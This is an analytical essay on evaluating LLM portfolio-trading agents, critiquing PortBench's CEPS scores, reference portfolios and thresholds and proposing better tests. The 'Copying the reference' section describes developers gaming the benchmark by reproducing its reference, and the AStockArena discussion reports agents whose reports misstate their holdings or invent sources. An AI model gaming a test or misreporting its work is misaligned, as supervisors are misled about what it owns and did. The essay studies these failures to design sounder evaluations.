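PortBench handles information well because it gives every model the same dated snapshot. Its objective is less clear because the May version's prompt tells the model to maximise the Sharpe ratio within the client's limits, while the drawdown gate is based on the worst loss. An agent could therefore follow the prompt and still fail the gate. The formula for the reference portfolio, as printed in May, also omits the client's limits, so the "right answer" for a conservative client could be almost entirely shares. The October version adds those limits.

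### The five stage scores

Zhao and colleagues score each stage between 0 and 1 by comparing the agent with the reference. An asterisk marks the reference's value.

1. *View.* The model rates each of *n* assets from −1 (most pessimistic) to +1. The score is S1 = 1 − Σ|*v* − *v*\*| / 2*n*.
2. *Signal.* A view above 0.2 becomes "buy", one below −0.2 becomes "sell", and anything between is "hold". S2 is the share of assets with the same signal as the reference.
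3. *Weights.* S3 is the average of an accuracy score and a diversification score. Accuracy is 1 − ½Σ|*w* − *w*\*|, which equals the share of the portfolio that the two allocations have in common. Diversification averages two further terms. One is 1 − Σ*Wρ*, where *W* is the weight in an asset class and *ρ* the average correlation inside it (counted as zero if negative). The other is (1 − *r*)/2, where *r* is the weighted average correlation between classes.
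4. *Turnover.* If the agent trades a fraction *τ* of the portfolio, S4 = 1 − |*τ* − *τ*\*| / max(*τ*, *τ*\*).
5. *Risk state.* Code calculates value at risk, drawdown over the lookback period and a yes/no flag for rebalancing, once for the agent's weights and once for the reference's. A matching flag earns half of S5. The other half is 1 minus the average relative error in the two risk figures, with a floor of zero.

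CEPS combines them:

CEPS = mean of the five scores − 0.1 × (sum of all downward steps from one stage to the next),

clipped to between 0 and 1. The clip never matters, because a penalty this small can't push the result out of that range.

A hypothetical agent with three funds shows how the calculation works.

| Fund | View: agent / reference | Signal: agent / reference | Weight before | Agent's new weight | Reference weight |
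|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | −0.4 / −1.0 | sell / sell | 35% | 30% | 0% |
| Bonds | +0.3 / +0.5 | buy / buy | 45% | 50% | 60% |
| Gold | +0.1 / +0.3 | hold / buy | 20% | 20% | 40% |

The errors in the views add up to 1.0, so S1 = 1 − 1.0/6 = 0.83. Two of three signals match, so S2 = 0.67. If the correlations inside the three classes are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5, and the correlation between classes is 0.1, diversification is 0.485. Together with a 70% overlap in allocations, this gives S3 = 0.59. The agent trades 10% of the portfolio and the reference 70%, so S4 = 0.14. The rebalancing flags differ because only the reference moves any fund by more than the 5-percentage-point trigger. With value at risk of 1.2% against 0.8% and a drawdown of 5% against 4%, S5 = 0.31.

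The mean is 0.51. The downward steps are 0.17, 0.07 and 0.45, which total 0.69, so CEPS = 0.51 − 0.07 = 0.44.

### What CEPS gives weight to

The penalty changes how much each stage counts. When the scores fall at every step, as they often do, the formula reduces to

CEPS = 0.1 × S1 + 0.2 × (S2 + S3 + S4) + 0.3 × S5.

The risk state therefore counts three times as much as the model's view of the market, although code calculates the risk state and the model never receives it. In the October results, most of that stage's score seems to come from the yes/no flag. Each model made eleven decisions in 2024, so one matching flag adds 0.5/11, or 0.045, to its average S5. Of the 30 published averages, 26 are exact multiples of 0.045 (including zero), as they would be if the risk figures had added nothing. Under the balanced profile, GLM-5.1 appears to have matched the flag on nine dates and Qwen3.6-Plus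 on two. This difference accounts for 0.064 of GLM-5.1's 0.084 lead in CEPS, before penalties.

The turnover score compares only how much the agent and the reference traded, so an agent that bought everything the reference sold could get full marks. It also treats the reference's amount as correct. On 1 March 2024 the reference traded 174% of the portfolio's value, counting purchases and sales, while Qwen3.6-Plus traded 5% and scored about 0.03. At PortBench's costs, trading 174% every month would use up around 3% of the portfolio a year, and many clients would prefer an agent that traded as little as Qwen3.6-Plus did.

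Despite its name, the "Cross-Stage Error Propagation Score" also can't show whether errors in one stage cause errors in the next. A fall from 0.59 to 0.14 may mean that poor weights caused poor turnover, or only that turnover is harder to match. Zhao and colleagues tested propagation directly in a separate diagnostic, where the model also writes its own execution and risk plans. They replaced one stage's output with the reference's and reran the later stages. Correcting the view raised the average later score by 0.165 in normal conditions, mostly because signals follow from views almost by definition. Correcting the signals or the weights raised it by less than 0.01. In the stress windows, correcting the weights lowered it by 0.042. Errors in the view therefore clearly carry forward, but there is little evidence that errors in the signals or weights do.

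PortBench calculates CEPS for each decision and then averages the results, so readers can't calculate it from a table of average stage scores. Suppose two neighbouring stages score 0.8 and 0.4 on one date, then 0.4 and 0.8 on the next. Both stages average 0.6, with no drop from one to the next, but the first date still incurred a penalty. GLM-5.1's balanced averages would give a CEPS of 0.403, but the published value is 0.384.

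The stage averages give an upper bound on CEPS that can be used to check published scores, because averaging can hide downward steps but can't create them. In the May version, DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks first under the conservative profile with a CEPS of 0.436, but the upper bound from its stage averages is only 0.422. At least one of its published figures must be wrong, and its first place may not hold, since GLM-5.1 is second with 0.421.

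### Hindsight or lookback

The May reference is the portfolio that would have had the highest Sharpe ratio, given each asset's actual return after the decision date and covariances estimated from past data. Zhao and colleagues defended this by arguing that the reference is used only for scoring and the agent never sees it. That prevents the agent from cheating, but its decisions are still held to a standard that requires foresight.

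For example, if two funds are equally risky and, on the evidence available, equally likely to do better next month, a careful agent splits the money equally. The hindsight reference puts everything into whichever fund won, so the careful agent always gets an accuracy score of 0.5. An agent that bets everything on one fund gets 1 or 0, which also averages 0.5. The score therefore gives no credit for diversifying, and in a single month the agent that bets everything has an even chance of a perfect score.

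The October reference is much fairer because it uses only the previous 60 daily observations. But its views come from recent returns, so it rewards agents for following trends. On 19 February 2020 the S&P 500 had gained about 9% over 60 trading days, and an agent optimistic about shares would have scored well just before the crash. At the low in March, the reference favoured selling. Trend-following has worked in many markets over long periods but tends to do badly in sharp rebounds, such as the one in spring 2009.

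Sixty days is also too short a period to estimate expected returns well. For a share fund with 16% annual volatility, an estimate of the annual return from the average over 60 days has a standard error of about 33 percentage points. An agent that disagrees with a reference based on 60 days of returns may be giving less weight to noise.

The choice of reference has a modest effect on how the models rank. GLM-5.1 came first under both references, and the two full rankings have a correlation of 0.77, which means that a typical model among the ten moves about two places. The rankings in the two versions of the paper differ much more. Under the balanced profile, their correlation is only 0.36, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash falls from second to last. Other parts of the benchmark also changed between versions, so the difference can't all be attributed to the reference. Even a stable ranking doesn't justify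 a pass mark, because a pass mark depends on the level of the scores rather than their order.

### The "risk-safe" thresholds

The May version sets a minimum CEPS in each stress window and calls a model "risk-safe" if it meets that minimum. It also reports stress scores for twelve combinations of model and investor profile, so readers can apply the thresholds themselves.

| Window | Threshold | Published scores | Combinations that pass |
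|---|---|---|---|
| China shock, 2015–16 | 0.40 | 0.407 to 0.570 | 12 of 12 |
| COVID crash, 2020 | 0.45 | 0.454 to 0.488 | 12 of 12 |
| Crypto collapse, 2022 | 0.50 | 0.328 to 0.502 | 1 of 12 |

(DeepSeek-V4-Flash has identical scores and drawdowns under two profiles, which is probably a copying error.)

Zhao and colleagues say the three thresholds are meant to identify models whose decisions get worse under stress, but they don't derive the numbers or explain why 0.45 should count as safe and 0.44 as unsafe. It is also puzzling that the highest threshold is for 2022, when scores were lowest. If the thresholds allowed for difficulty, that window would presumably have the lowest. One could argue that the standard should be stricter in 2022 because bad decisions cost more then, but the paper doesn't make this argument.

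The number of passes is sensitive to the threshold. Lowering the 2022 threshold to 0.45 would raise it from one to eight. The scores also average very few decisions, because the May version rebalanced monthly and its 2020 window has only four months. If CEPS had a standard deviation of 0.08 across decisions, the standard error of a four-decision average would be 0.04, nearly as large as the gap between one threshold and the next.

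An evaluator also can't apply these thresholds to newer results. In the May version, S3 is around 0.75 for nearly every model, which the printed formula can't produce. Zhao and colleagues report that the reference held five or six assets and that no model put as much as 8% into any asset, so a model's allocation could overlap with the reference by at most 48%. Even with perfect diversification, S3 would be no higher than 0.74. A worked example in the paper suggests why the reported scores are higher. It uses the *average* error per asset where the formula uses half the total error. With more than 70 assets, the average error is tiny for almost any portfolio.

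In the October version, S3 is between 0.26 and 0.31, which lowers CEPS. The highest CEPS in the main results is 0.393, in the calm year of 2024, so no model would reach even the lowest of the old thresholds. The October version drops the risk-safe label and reports only the drawdown gate. Dropping the label seems right, because an unjustified threshold is worse than none if readers take "safe" literally.

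### How to justify a pass mark

An evaluator who still wants a threshold has three reasonable ways to set one. The most direct is to ask experts. Medical licensing boards often set pass marks by asking examiners how a barely competent candidate would do on each question. For a trading agent, the evaluator could give the same snapshots to ten portfolio managers, score their allocations with the same formula, and set the threshold near the bottom of their range of scores. If competent managers average 0.35 against the lookback reference, a threshold of 0.50 doesn't measure competence. This method is expensive, and the managers must not recognise the crisis, which is difficult to ensure for March 2020.

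A decision-quality threshold is too low if an agent following a simple rule can meet it. The evaluator should therefore run several such agents through the scorer, including one that gives every asset a neutral view of 0, one that always holds equal weights, and one that never trades. The neutral agent always gets an S1 of at least 0.5. If the reference views average 0.6 in absolute value, it gets 0.70, not far below the 0.74 to 0.81 that the ten models scored in October. Neither version of PortBench reports CEPS for its baseline portfolios, so it's hard to know how good a CEPS of 0.30 is.

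The strongest justification for a threshold would be to show that agents below it go on to lose more than those above it, in crises that the evaluator did not use to choose the threshold. The evidence for such a link is mixed. In the May version of PortBench, some models with a higher CEPS under stress still broke their drawdown limits. *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (2026) reports that long, unconstrained debate between agents could reduce raw returns even when the paper's measure of reasoning quality was at its maximum, because the agents drifted into agreeing with one another.

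Agents may also differ little in decision quality. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) gave several frontier models the same 416 situations from live crypto trading and found no statistically significant difference in the quality of their decisions, although some model families were much more consistent than others. If 416 situations weren't enough to distinguish the models, the 17 decisions in PortBench's 2020 window probably aren't either. An evaluator could still use a threshold to reject very poor agents, but probably not to distinguish between good ones.

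### Checking limits and stated reasons

Some tests of a decision need no theory of investing. If a client allows at most 40% in shares and crypto, a few lines of code can check each allocation against that limit. For a hard limit, the natural threshold is 100% compliance. All ten of PortBench's models would fail this test under the conservative profile.

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *LiveMACE*, built a fuller version for live markets. They gave agents hard trading rules and softer preferences, and a program checked each decision against both. Over 30 days in April and May 2026, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both gained between 5.7% and 5.8%, so a client who saw only the returns would have thought them equally good. But GPT-5.4 scored 0.63 for following the rules, compared with 0.85 for DeepSeek-V3.2, and passed the hard-rule checks only 68% of the time.

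The process scores were also steadier than returns. Over the month, pairs of agents swapped places 19 to 29 times in the return rankings and 0 to 8 times in the process rankings, depending on the type of agent. A useful threshold needs stable scores, but stability alone isn't strong evidence that the scores measure decision quality, because a ranking of agents by the length of their answers would probably be stable too.

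Another approach is to compare what an agent wrote with what it did. Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *AStockArena*, gave 13 models simulated accounts of a million yuan and let them trade ten Chinese technology-board shares three times a day from March to June 2026. They then ran eight checks on each occasion when a model traded:

- Four compare the agent's report, its orders and the system's responses with the actual change in its holdings.
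- Two look at evidence: whether the agent invented or distorted a source, and whether it ignored an important fact.
- Two look at the agent's picture of its own account, and at whether each trade makes sense in light of its previous one in the same share.

The check for ignored facts is a good model for a fair reference. The annotators listed the key facts from material available at the time, without seeing the agent's report, its trade or later prices, and finalized the list before comparing it with the agent's output. The agent did not have to agree with anyone's investment view, because it could pass by explaining why a fact didn't matter.

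Of 1,070 trading occasions, 73% had at least one problem, with rates ranging from 52% to 91% across models. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest return, 10.8%, and had problems on 68% of occasions. On a quarter of Qwen3 235B's trading occasions, the model's report did not match the change in its account. That error is serious under any investment philosophy, because a supervisor who reads the reports will be wrong about what the agent owns.

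The 73% error rate may be less serious than it sounds. Most of it comes from the two evidence checks, and it includes some cases where the records held too little information to decide. Without scores for human traders, it is unclear whether 73% is unusual, since a busy professional might also often leave out a key fact. GPT-5.1 has no error rate because it never traded, so an evaluator who sets a maximum error rate should also require a minimum number of trades.

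Liu and colleagues also replayed the accounts without the flagged trades. Removing the trades with evidence problems raised the average return by 8.9 percentage points, which suggests that the check identifies bad trades. However, trading less may itself have helped, and removing the same number of trades at random would test this.

Checking whether an agent's reasons match its trades is of limited use, because a model can write a good explanation for a decision it made on other grounds. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) uses a second model to label whether each explanation cites prices, news or current holdings, but a citation doesn't show that the information affected the trade. A more informative test in the same paper delays the agent's actions by a few days and measures how much return is lost. The delay systematically hurt performance, so the agents were responding to current information in some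 way, regardless of the explanations they wrote.

A model can also give sound reasons for each trade and still build a poor portfolio. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) describes a model that strongly favoured pairs of closely linked shares. It justified each company separately and did not account for the fact that the shares would fall together. A reviewer who reads one explanation at a time would miss this, so the evaluator should also score the whole allocation.

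### Can a language model be the judge?

Experts are slow and expensive, so many benchmarks use a language model to grade the agent's work against a rubric, or written list of criteria. *TraderBench* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case against this practice. In that study, three models graded the same set of GPT-5.2 answers out of 100.

| Part of the test | Gemini-3-Flash as judge | GPT-5.2 as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | Gap between highest and lowest |
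|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding facts | 78.2 | 50.6 | 49.4 | 28.8 |
| Financial reasoning | 81.7 | 87.3 | 68.3 | 19.0 |
| Options | 58.8 | 62.1 | 55.7 | 6.4 |
| Crypto trading | 47.1 | 47.4 | 47.4 | 0.3 |
| **Overall** | 66.5 | 61.9 | 55.2 | 11.3 |

With a pass mark of 60, the same answers would pass with two judges and fail with the third. A fixed correction for strictness wouldn't help, because Gemini-3-Flash gave much higher scores than GPT-5.2 for finding facts but lower scores for reasoning and options. The crypto scores hardly changed because they come from returns, Sharpe ratio, win rate and drawdown, not from a judge. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend scoring by performance where possible, and otherwise using several judges and calibrating them against human experts.

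Their results also suggest that a judge who reads only an agent's explanation could rate it too highly, because an agent can describe a hedge convincingly but get its size wrong. On options, the 12 models scored 80 to 93 for calculating profits and losses and 65 to 75 for their choice of strategy, but only 18 to 53 for the figures that show how an option's value responds to market changes.

The table overstates the case for performance scores. They don't vary between judges, because no judge is involved, but they can still vary with luck. Yuan and colleagues ran each model once on six crypto tasks, and the large differences between repeated runs in other trading tests suggest that this is too few. Scores can also be stable because a model does very little. Seven of the 12 models scored between 32 and 34 whether the price data were clean or full of false signals, probably because they hardly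 traded or just held what they had. Yuan and colleagues call this robustness through inaction.

Model judges also do much better on narrower questions. In *AStockArena*, two people with finance training labelled the trades, and outside practitioners helped settle disagreements. Liu and colleagues then gave GPT-6 Pro and GPT-6 Astra the same records and a few labelled examples, and asked them for categories instead of marks out of 100. The models agreed with the experts' final labels 94% and 92% of the time on average. The two annotators had agreed 96% of the time before discussion.

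These figures are encouraging, but high agreement is easy to achieve when nearly every case has the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by scoring perfect agreement as 1 and the agreement expected by chance as 0. On whether successive trades made sense together, GPT-6 Pro agreed with the experts 93% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.38. Errors also add up across the four judged checks. If they were independent, GPT-6 Pro would match the experts on all four for only about 77% of trades.

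Model judges seem good enough for specific questions that a person could settle from the records, such as whether the agent misquoted a source. They are not yet a sound basis for a pass mark on overall "reasoning quality". The evaluator should use judges from at least two developers, since a model may favour writing like its own. In *LiveMACE*, for example, a Qwen model graded the use of tools, and Qwen3-Max received the highest average grade, though this could be a coincidence. The evaluator should also withhold later prices from the judges, since a model trained on human writing may share people's outcome bias.

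### Copying the reference

Developers can copy any published reference, and PortBench's lookback reference is especially easy to copy because each snapshot contains the 60 days of prices needed to calculate it. A developer could write a short program that reproduces the reference's views, signals and weights, and have the language model repeat the program's output.

In the three-fund example, this agent would get full marks on four stages and 0.75 on weights, where even the reference loses points for diversification. Its CEPS would be 0.93, while the best of the ten real models scored 0.393 in October. Yet it would have bought shares as the market peaked in February 2020 and sold them at the bottom. Any CEPS threshold high enough to exclude this agent would also exclude all ten real models.

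The hindsight reference is much harder to copy honestly, but a model that remembers the crisis can approximate it. An evaluator must therefore choose between a reference that developers can imitate and one that rewards memory or luck. The first is preferable because an evaluator can detect imitation, for example by scoring the agent again with a 120-day lookback that the developer doesn't know about. An agent that reasons about the market should do about equally well both times, while one that imitates the reference will lose much of its advantage.

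A better defence is for the evaluator to define a range of acceptable decisions for each date instead of treating one portfolio as the right answer. A decision could qualify if it stayed within the client's limits, kept estimated volatility below a set ceiling, avoided a large bet on a single group of linked assets, and didn't reverse last week's trade without explanation. An agent would pass if, say, 95% of its decisions fell within that range. Developers could still design agents to satisfy these rules, but those agents would at least be behaving as the client wants. The test can identify agents whose decisions are defensible, but not which agent is best.

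## Separating degradation from a hard market

Detecting *degradation*, a worsening of the agent's own decisions under stress, requires a comparison with a calmer period, so a decision-quality threshold can't detect it. But a simple before-and-after comparison is misleading. If an agent's Sharpe ratio falls from 0.7 to −0.4, its decisions may have worsened, or it may have made the same kinds of decisions in a market where nearly everything fell.

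### Comparing the agent with a baseline

The remedy is to check how much a portfolio that involves no judgment changed between the same two periods, then subtract:

change relative to baseline = (agent in crisis − agent in calm) − (baseline in crisis − baseline in calm).

Economists call this method *difference in differences*. The table applies it to the Sharpe ratios that Zhao and colleagues report for the balanced profile in the October version of PortBench. The baseline is the equal-weight portfolio, and the last column is calculated from unrounded figures.

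| Period | Average of ten models | Equal weight | Models' change from 2024 | Equal weight's change from 2024 | Models' change relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (normal) | 0.70 | 0.71 | – | – | – |
| China shock, 2015–16 | −0.37 | −1.05 | −1.07 | −1.76 | +0.68 |
| COVID crash, 2020 | −0.10 | −0.60 | −0.80 | −1.31 | +0.52 |
| Market decline, 2022 | −1.29 | −0.54 | −1.99 | −1.25 | −0.74 |

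The models' scores fell in every crisis, but the equal-weight portfolio fell further in 2015–16 and 2020, so only the 2022 decline looks like degradation. Without this comparison, every decline would look as if stress had made the models worse.

### Other explanations for 2022

The calculation assumes that an agent's results would have moved in line with the baseline's if its judgment had stayed the same. This is reasonable if the two held similar assets, but they probably didn't. The balanced profile requires at least 20% in bonds and cash, which make up only 19 of PortBench's 183 series, or about 10%. If the list of eligible assets has similar proportions, the models were required to hold more in bonds and cash than the baseline did in every period.

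A permanent preference for bonds would produce much the same pattern as the one in the table, because bonds helped in the first two crises but fell along with shares in 2022. A bond-heavy portfolio left unchanged since 2015 could therefore seem to improve in two crises and degrade in the third.

The Sharpe ratio makes this problem worse, because the same loss produces a lower ratio when volatility is low. The next table uses approximate annualized returns on US shares and bonds from May to December 2022, volatilities typical of those months, and PortBench's fixed risk-free rate of 4%.

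| Asset | Return over the window | Annual rate | Volatility | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US shares | −6% | −9% | 24% | −0.54 |
| US bonds | −4% | −6% | 8% | −1.25 |

Bonds lost less money but had a much lower Sharpe ratio. An agent that moved its client from shares to bonds in May 2022 would have reduced the loss but still appeared to degrade when judged by Sharpe ratio. The evaluator should repeat the comparison using total return and maximum drawdown. If the agent did worse than the baseline on those measures too, degradation becomes a more plausible explanation.

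Running the same calculation on other fixed portfolios would also help. PortBench already includes one with 60% in shares and 40% in bonds. This portfolio involves no judgment, so any change relative to equal weighting must come from its holdings. If its figure for 2022 is also around −0.7, we can infer little about the models' decisions from their −0.74.

The models also made decisions weekly in the crises but only monthly in 2024. If an agent trades a fifth of its portfolio at each decision, trading at PortBench's rates costs about 0.4% a year with monthly decisions and 1.6% with weekly ones. For a portfolio with 12% volatility, the extra cost lowers the Sharpe ratio by about 0.1, far less than 0.74. Weekly decisions also give an agent more chances to buy too early in a long decline, an effect this cost estimate leaves out. However, the models also traded weekly in 2015–16 and 2020, when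 they held up better than the baseline, so frequency alone is unlikely to explain 2022. Rerunning 2024 with weekly decisions would settle the question with little effort.

Finally, the result could be chance. If *ρ* is the correlation between the agent's returns and the baseline's, and the crisis and calm periods last *T*₁ and *T*₀ years, the standard error of the relative change in the Sharpe ratio is roughly

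√[2(1 − *ρ*)(1/*T*₁ + 1/*T*₀)].

For the eight-month window in 2022 and a calm year, this gives a standard error of 0.71 if the correlation is 0.9 and 0.39 if it is 0.97. A change of −0.74 would be unremarkable in the first case and close to two standard errors in the second. Averaging ten models removes some of the noise, but not the noise from tendencies the models share. There are also only three crises in which to check whether a pattern repeats, and the results differ between them.

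The 2022 result is a good reason to examine what the models held and when they traded, but it is not enough to show that their judgment failed.

### Decision scores can rise in a crisis

Decision scores, like returns, are hard to compare across markets, because the reference used to score decisions also changes with the market. For example, PortBench's May version reports CEPS, its composite decision score, in all three crises for 12 combinations of model and investor profile. In 30 of the 36 comparisons, the crisis score is higher than the same combination's score in 2024, which, taken literally, would mean that crises made the models better at managing money.

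Zhao and colleagues recognise that this is a mechanical effect. They attribute it to the reference portfolio being close to equal weights in 2024, which limited the range of possible scores, and moving away from equal weights in the crises. But the 2024 reference held only five or six assets, with as much as half its money in one of them. The score for portfolio weights also rose in only 15 of the 36 comparisons, so that score can't be the main cause.

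The stage scores point to a different cause. The signal score, which counts how often the model and the reference agree on "buy", "hold" or "sell", rose in all 36 comparisons. The score for the model's views fell in all 24 comparisons with 2020 and 2022, although the signals are simply the views sorted into three categories. Larger market moves would explain both results. In this example, an agent has the same mildly pessimistic view of a fund in a calm month and a crisis month:

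| Month | Agent's view | Reference's view | View score | Agent's signal | Reference's signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.85 | sell | hold |
| Crisis | −0.4 | −1.0 | 0.70 | sell | sell |

The view score can fall and the signal can change from wrong to right without any change in the agent. The view score falls because the reference has moved further from the agent's view. The signal becomes right because a crisis produces fewer small moves, so the reference is "hold" less often and an agent with roughly the right direction gets more credit.

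The opposite mistake is to read too much into a falling score. The May paper reports that Hunyuan3-Preview was the only model whose CEPS dropped in 2022 under the conservative profile, and attributes the drop to a collapse in risk monitoring from 0.305 to 0.147. But 0.305 is the model's score under the balanced profile. Its conservative score in 2024 was 0.256, so the real fall was about a third smaller. Half of the risk-monitoring score depends on whether the model's rebalancing flag matches the reference's, and the 2022 window has only about eight monthly decisions, so two more mismatched flags would account for the whole fall. In the 2020 crash, the model's risk-monitoring score was 0.473, well above its level in the calm year.

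Subtracting a baseline would also help here. An evaluator could score a simple agent, such as one that never trades, in both periods. If that agent's CEPS rises by 0.10 in the crisis, a model whose CEPS rises by only 0.04 has probably done worse.

### Giving the models fixed inputs

PortBench's October version provides more direct evidence from risk-management tasks with fixed inputs. In an ordinary replay, an agent that made poor choices in February faces a harder problem in March. Fixed inputs remove this effect because the model's earlier choices don't determine the situation it assesses. Zhao and colleagues compare 330 episodes from the normal period with 570 from the crises.

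| What the model had to decide | Normal | Crisis | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which risk action to take | 0.927 | 0.884 | −0.043 |
| How large an adjustment to make | 0.917 | 0.857 | −0.060 |

The models chose the wrong action 11.6% of the time, up from 7.3%. This is better evidence of degradation than the Sharpe ratios, because neither market luck nor an inherited portfolio affects the error rate.

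The evidence for a fall in correct actions is probably weaker than 900 independent episodes would provide. The counts match ten models and three investor profiles tested on 11 calm dates and 19 crisis dates. If the episodes were independent, the fall would be about 2.2 standard errors, which chance alone would seldom produce. But the 30 episodes on each date share the same market. If their results have a correlation of just 0.1, the fall is only about 1.1 standard errors.

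The crisis questions may also have been harder. In a calm month, the right action might nearly always be to leave the portfolio alone, so a model that did this by default would score well. In a crisis, the right action varies more. An evaluator can test this by applying a simple rule to the same episodes, such as "reduce risk if value at risk exceeds the limit, otherwise do nothing". If the rule's accuracy falls by as much as the models' accuracy, the tasks got harder, which may fully explain the models' lower scores.

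The written questions in the May version also have fixed inputs, which makes them a useful contrast. The ten models' average accuracy was 0.767 on questions from falling markets, 0.754 on those from rising markets and 0.729 on those from markets without a clear trend. Many of these questions ask for a calculation, such as the weights that minimise the variance of a two-asset portfolio. The small differences in accuracy mean little because the mix of questions varies somewhat between markets, but the results show no sign that falling prices disrupt the models' arithmetic. If crises do degrade the models' performance, they more likely affect decisions about what to do.

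### Agents in rising and falling years

Testing agents over longer histories would make the results depend less on a few crises. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested two published agents, FinMem and FinAgent, on US shares between 2004 and 2024. Their framework, FINSABER, chooses stocks from the S&P 500's membership at the start of each one-year window and includes companies that later left the exchange. Each agent then decides daily whether to buy, sell or hold each stock.

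They classified a year as rising if the S&P 500 gained at least 20%, falling if it lost at least 20%, and sideways otherwise. The table shows average Sharpe ratios.

| Strategy | Rising years | Falling years | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 0.61 | −0.28 | −0.89 |
| FinAgent | 0.12 | −0.38 | −0.50 |
| FinMem | −0.19 | −0.97 | −0.78 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the agents are too cautious in rising markets and too aggressive in falling ones. FinAgent and FinMem both trailed buy and hold in rising and falling years, but FinAgent's shortfall narrowed from 0.49 in rising years to 0.10 in falling ones, and FinMem's from 0.80 to 0.69. Neither agent degraded relative to that baseline when the market fell.

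A low Sharpe ratio also can't show whether an agent was too cautious or too aggressive, because trading the wrong shares at the wrong times lowers it in any market. The amount of market risk the agent took would be more informative. Li and colleagues estimate this with a regression:

agent's return − risk-free rate = α + β × (market return − risk-free rate) + error.

β measures how strongly the agent's returns move with the market, and α is the return that market exposure doesn't explain. When the agents traded stocks with strong recent gains, β was 0.52 for FinMem and 0.76 for FinAgent, and neither had a statistically significant α. But these are averages over all years. The criticism is right if FinAgent's β was 0.4 in rising years and 1.0 in falling ones, but if it was 0.76 in both, the agent just didn't adapt. Evaluators can easily estimate β separately for calm and crisis periods, and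 they should do so in any replay that records daily values.

The study also contains less crisis data than its twenty-year span implies. 2008 appears to be the only falling year under the stated rule. The S&P 500 lost 19.95% between the first and last trading days of 2022, so that year just misses the threshold and counts as sideways. The falling-year column therefore covers many stocks but only one crisis, and accounts of that crisis are in the training data of any model trained on recent text. A 15% threshold would have added 2022 as a second, very different test.

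### Agents that drift from their instructions

An agent could also degrade over the course of a crisis by gradually giving less weight to its client's instructions. Safder, Gull and colleagues (2026) tested this in *FINPERSONA-BENCH*, using simulated markets where they could set an asset's true value and hide it from the agent. They gave 18 models one of three mandates: preserve capital, balance risk and return, or pursue growth. Each run lasted 200 trading days with one risky asset and cash, and they repeated it with five random seeds.

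In the crash scenario, the asset's true value declines and panic then pushes its price further down, by default to 8% below that value. One group of agents received the mandate only in their standing instructions. The other group also received it again after each day's market data, which Safder and colleagues call mandate re-grounding. The average maximum drawdown was 26.2% without the repetition and 22.9% with it, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.002).

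So a reminder reduced losses in a crash, on average. The paper also argues that the mandate loses influence as market information accumulates. Its evidence is that the gap in drawdown between the two groups was 4.4 times as large in the last quarter of the run as in the first. A fixed difference in risk tolerance, it says, would have produced a constant gap.

The gap in drawdown between two agents can widen even if neither makes any decisions, because drawdown accumulates as the market falls. Suppose one agent starts with 60% of its money in the asset and another with 50%, and neither ever trades. If the asset is down 5% after 50 days, their drawdowns are 3% and 2.5%, a gap of 0.5 points. If it is down 22% after 200 days, their drawdowns are 13.2% and 11%, and the gap is 2.2 points, 4.4 times as large.

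The setup also makes gradual forgetting an unlikely explanation. Safder and colleagues describe the agents without reminders as "stateless", meaning that each decision depends on the standing instructions and the current observation. If so, there is no growing conversation in which the mandate could get lost. Reminders may instead work because a mandate placed right before the model's answer has more influence on any day, including the first. In a smaller experiment, they replaced the reminder with irrelevant text of the same length, and the results suggested that the reminder's content mattered.

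Results from the flat market, where the asset has no clear trend, measure behaviour more directly. The three mandates had target cash holdings of 100%, 50% and 20%, an average of 57%. The agents' actual holdings averaged 49% with reminders and 36% without. The agents without reminders stayed about equally close to their targets for the first 100 days, then moved further away. This looks more like drift than the drawdown results do, but stress can't be the cause because the market was quiet.

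Reminders didn't help every agent. In the flat market, they brought 17 of 18 models closer to the capital-preservation mandate but moved 16 of 18 further from the growth mandate, apparently because an instruction to trade decisively encouraged pointless trades. In a simulated bubble, 78% of decisions by agents with reminders were consistent with the asset's true value, compared with 86% for agents without them. A developer who adds reminders after a failed crash test should therefore rerun the calm-period test too.

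PortBench resends the client's limits at every decision and keeps no memory of earlier reasoning, so it can't detect an agent that forgets its instructions during a long conversation. If a commercial agent keeps months of messages, the evaluator should run the crisis test with those messages in place. The evaluator can then clear the history, repeat the same decision, and see whether the agent's choice changes.

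### A test that isolates degradation

The best design is to give the agent the same task in calm and crisis markets, and to change as little else as possible. The evaluator could choose 30 calm dates and 30 crisis dates, spread over several crises. The client, starting portfolio, types of information, available actions, decision frequency and scoring rules would be the same on every date.

Crisis and calm dates will always differ in prices and news, but matching can remove many of the accidental differences. If the right answer is "reduce risk" on two-thirds of the crisis dates but only a tenth of the calm ones, the test may mostly measure how readily the agent sells. The evaluator should add calm dates when a portfolio had drifted over its limits, and crisis dates when no action was needed, until the proportions are similar.

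The scores should depend on the market as little as possible. Good candidates are whether the agent stayed within the client's limits, whether it reported its holdings correctly, and whether it chose the right risk action. A simple rule should take the same test as a baseline. In this hypothetical result, the score is the share of correct risk actions:

| | Calm | Crisis | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
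| Agent | 0.92 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| Simple rule | 0.85 | 0.78 | −0.07 |
| Difference | +0.07 | +0.02 | −0.05 |

The agent's score fell by 0.12 and the rule's fell by 0.07, so the best estimate of the agent's degradation is the difference, 0.05. The agent still did slightly better than the rule in the crisis, so replacing it with the rule would not help.

Repeated runs help, but extra dates help more. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 between dates and 0.10 between runs on the same date. The table shows the standard error of the agent's change in score from calm to crisis.

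| Dates in each condition | Runs per date | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 60 | 0.047 |
| 30 | 5 | 300 | 0.040 |
| 150 | 1 | 300 | 0.021 |

With 30 dates, a true decline of 0.05 would be hard to distinguish from chance, even with five runs per date. With 150 dates, the same decline would be more than two standard errors. These figures assume that the dates are independent, but dates from the same week are not, so the evaluator should also calculate the result separately for each crisis. A decline in four crises out of five is much more convincing than a large one in March 2020 alone.

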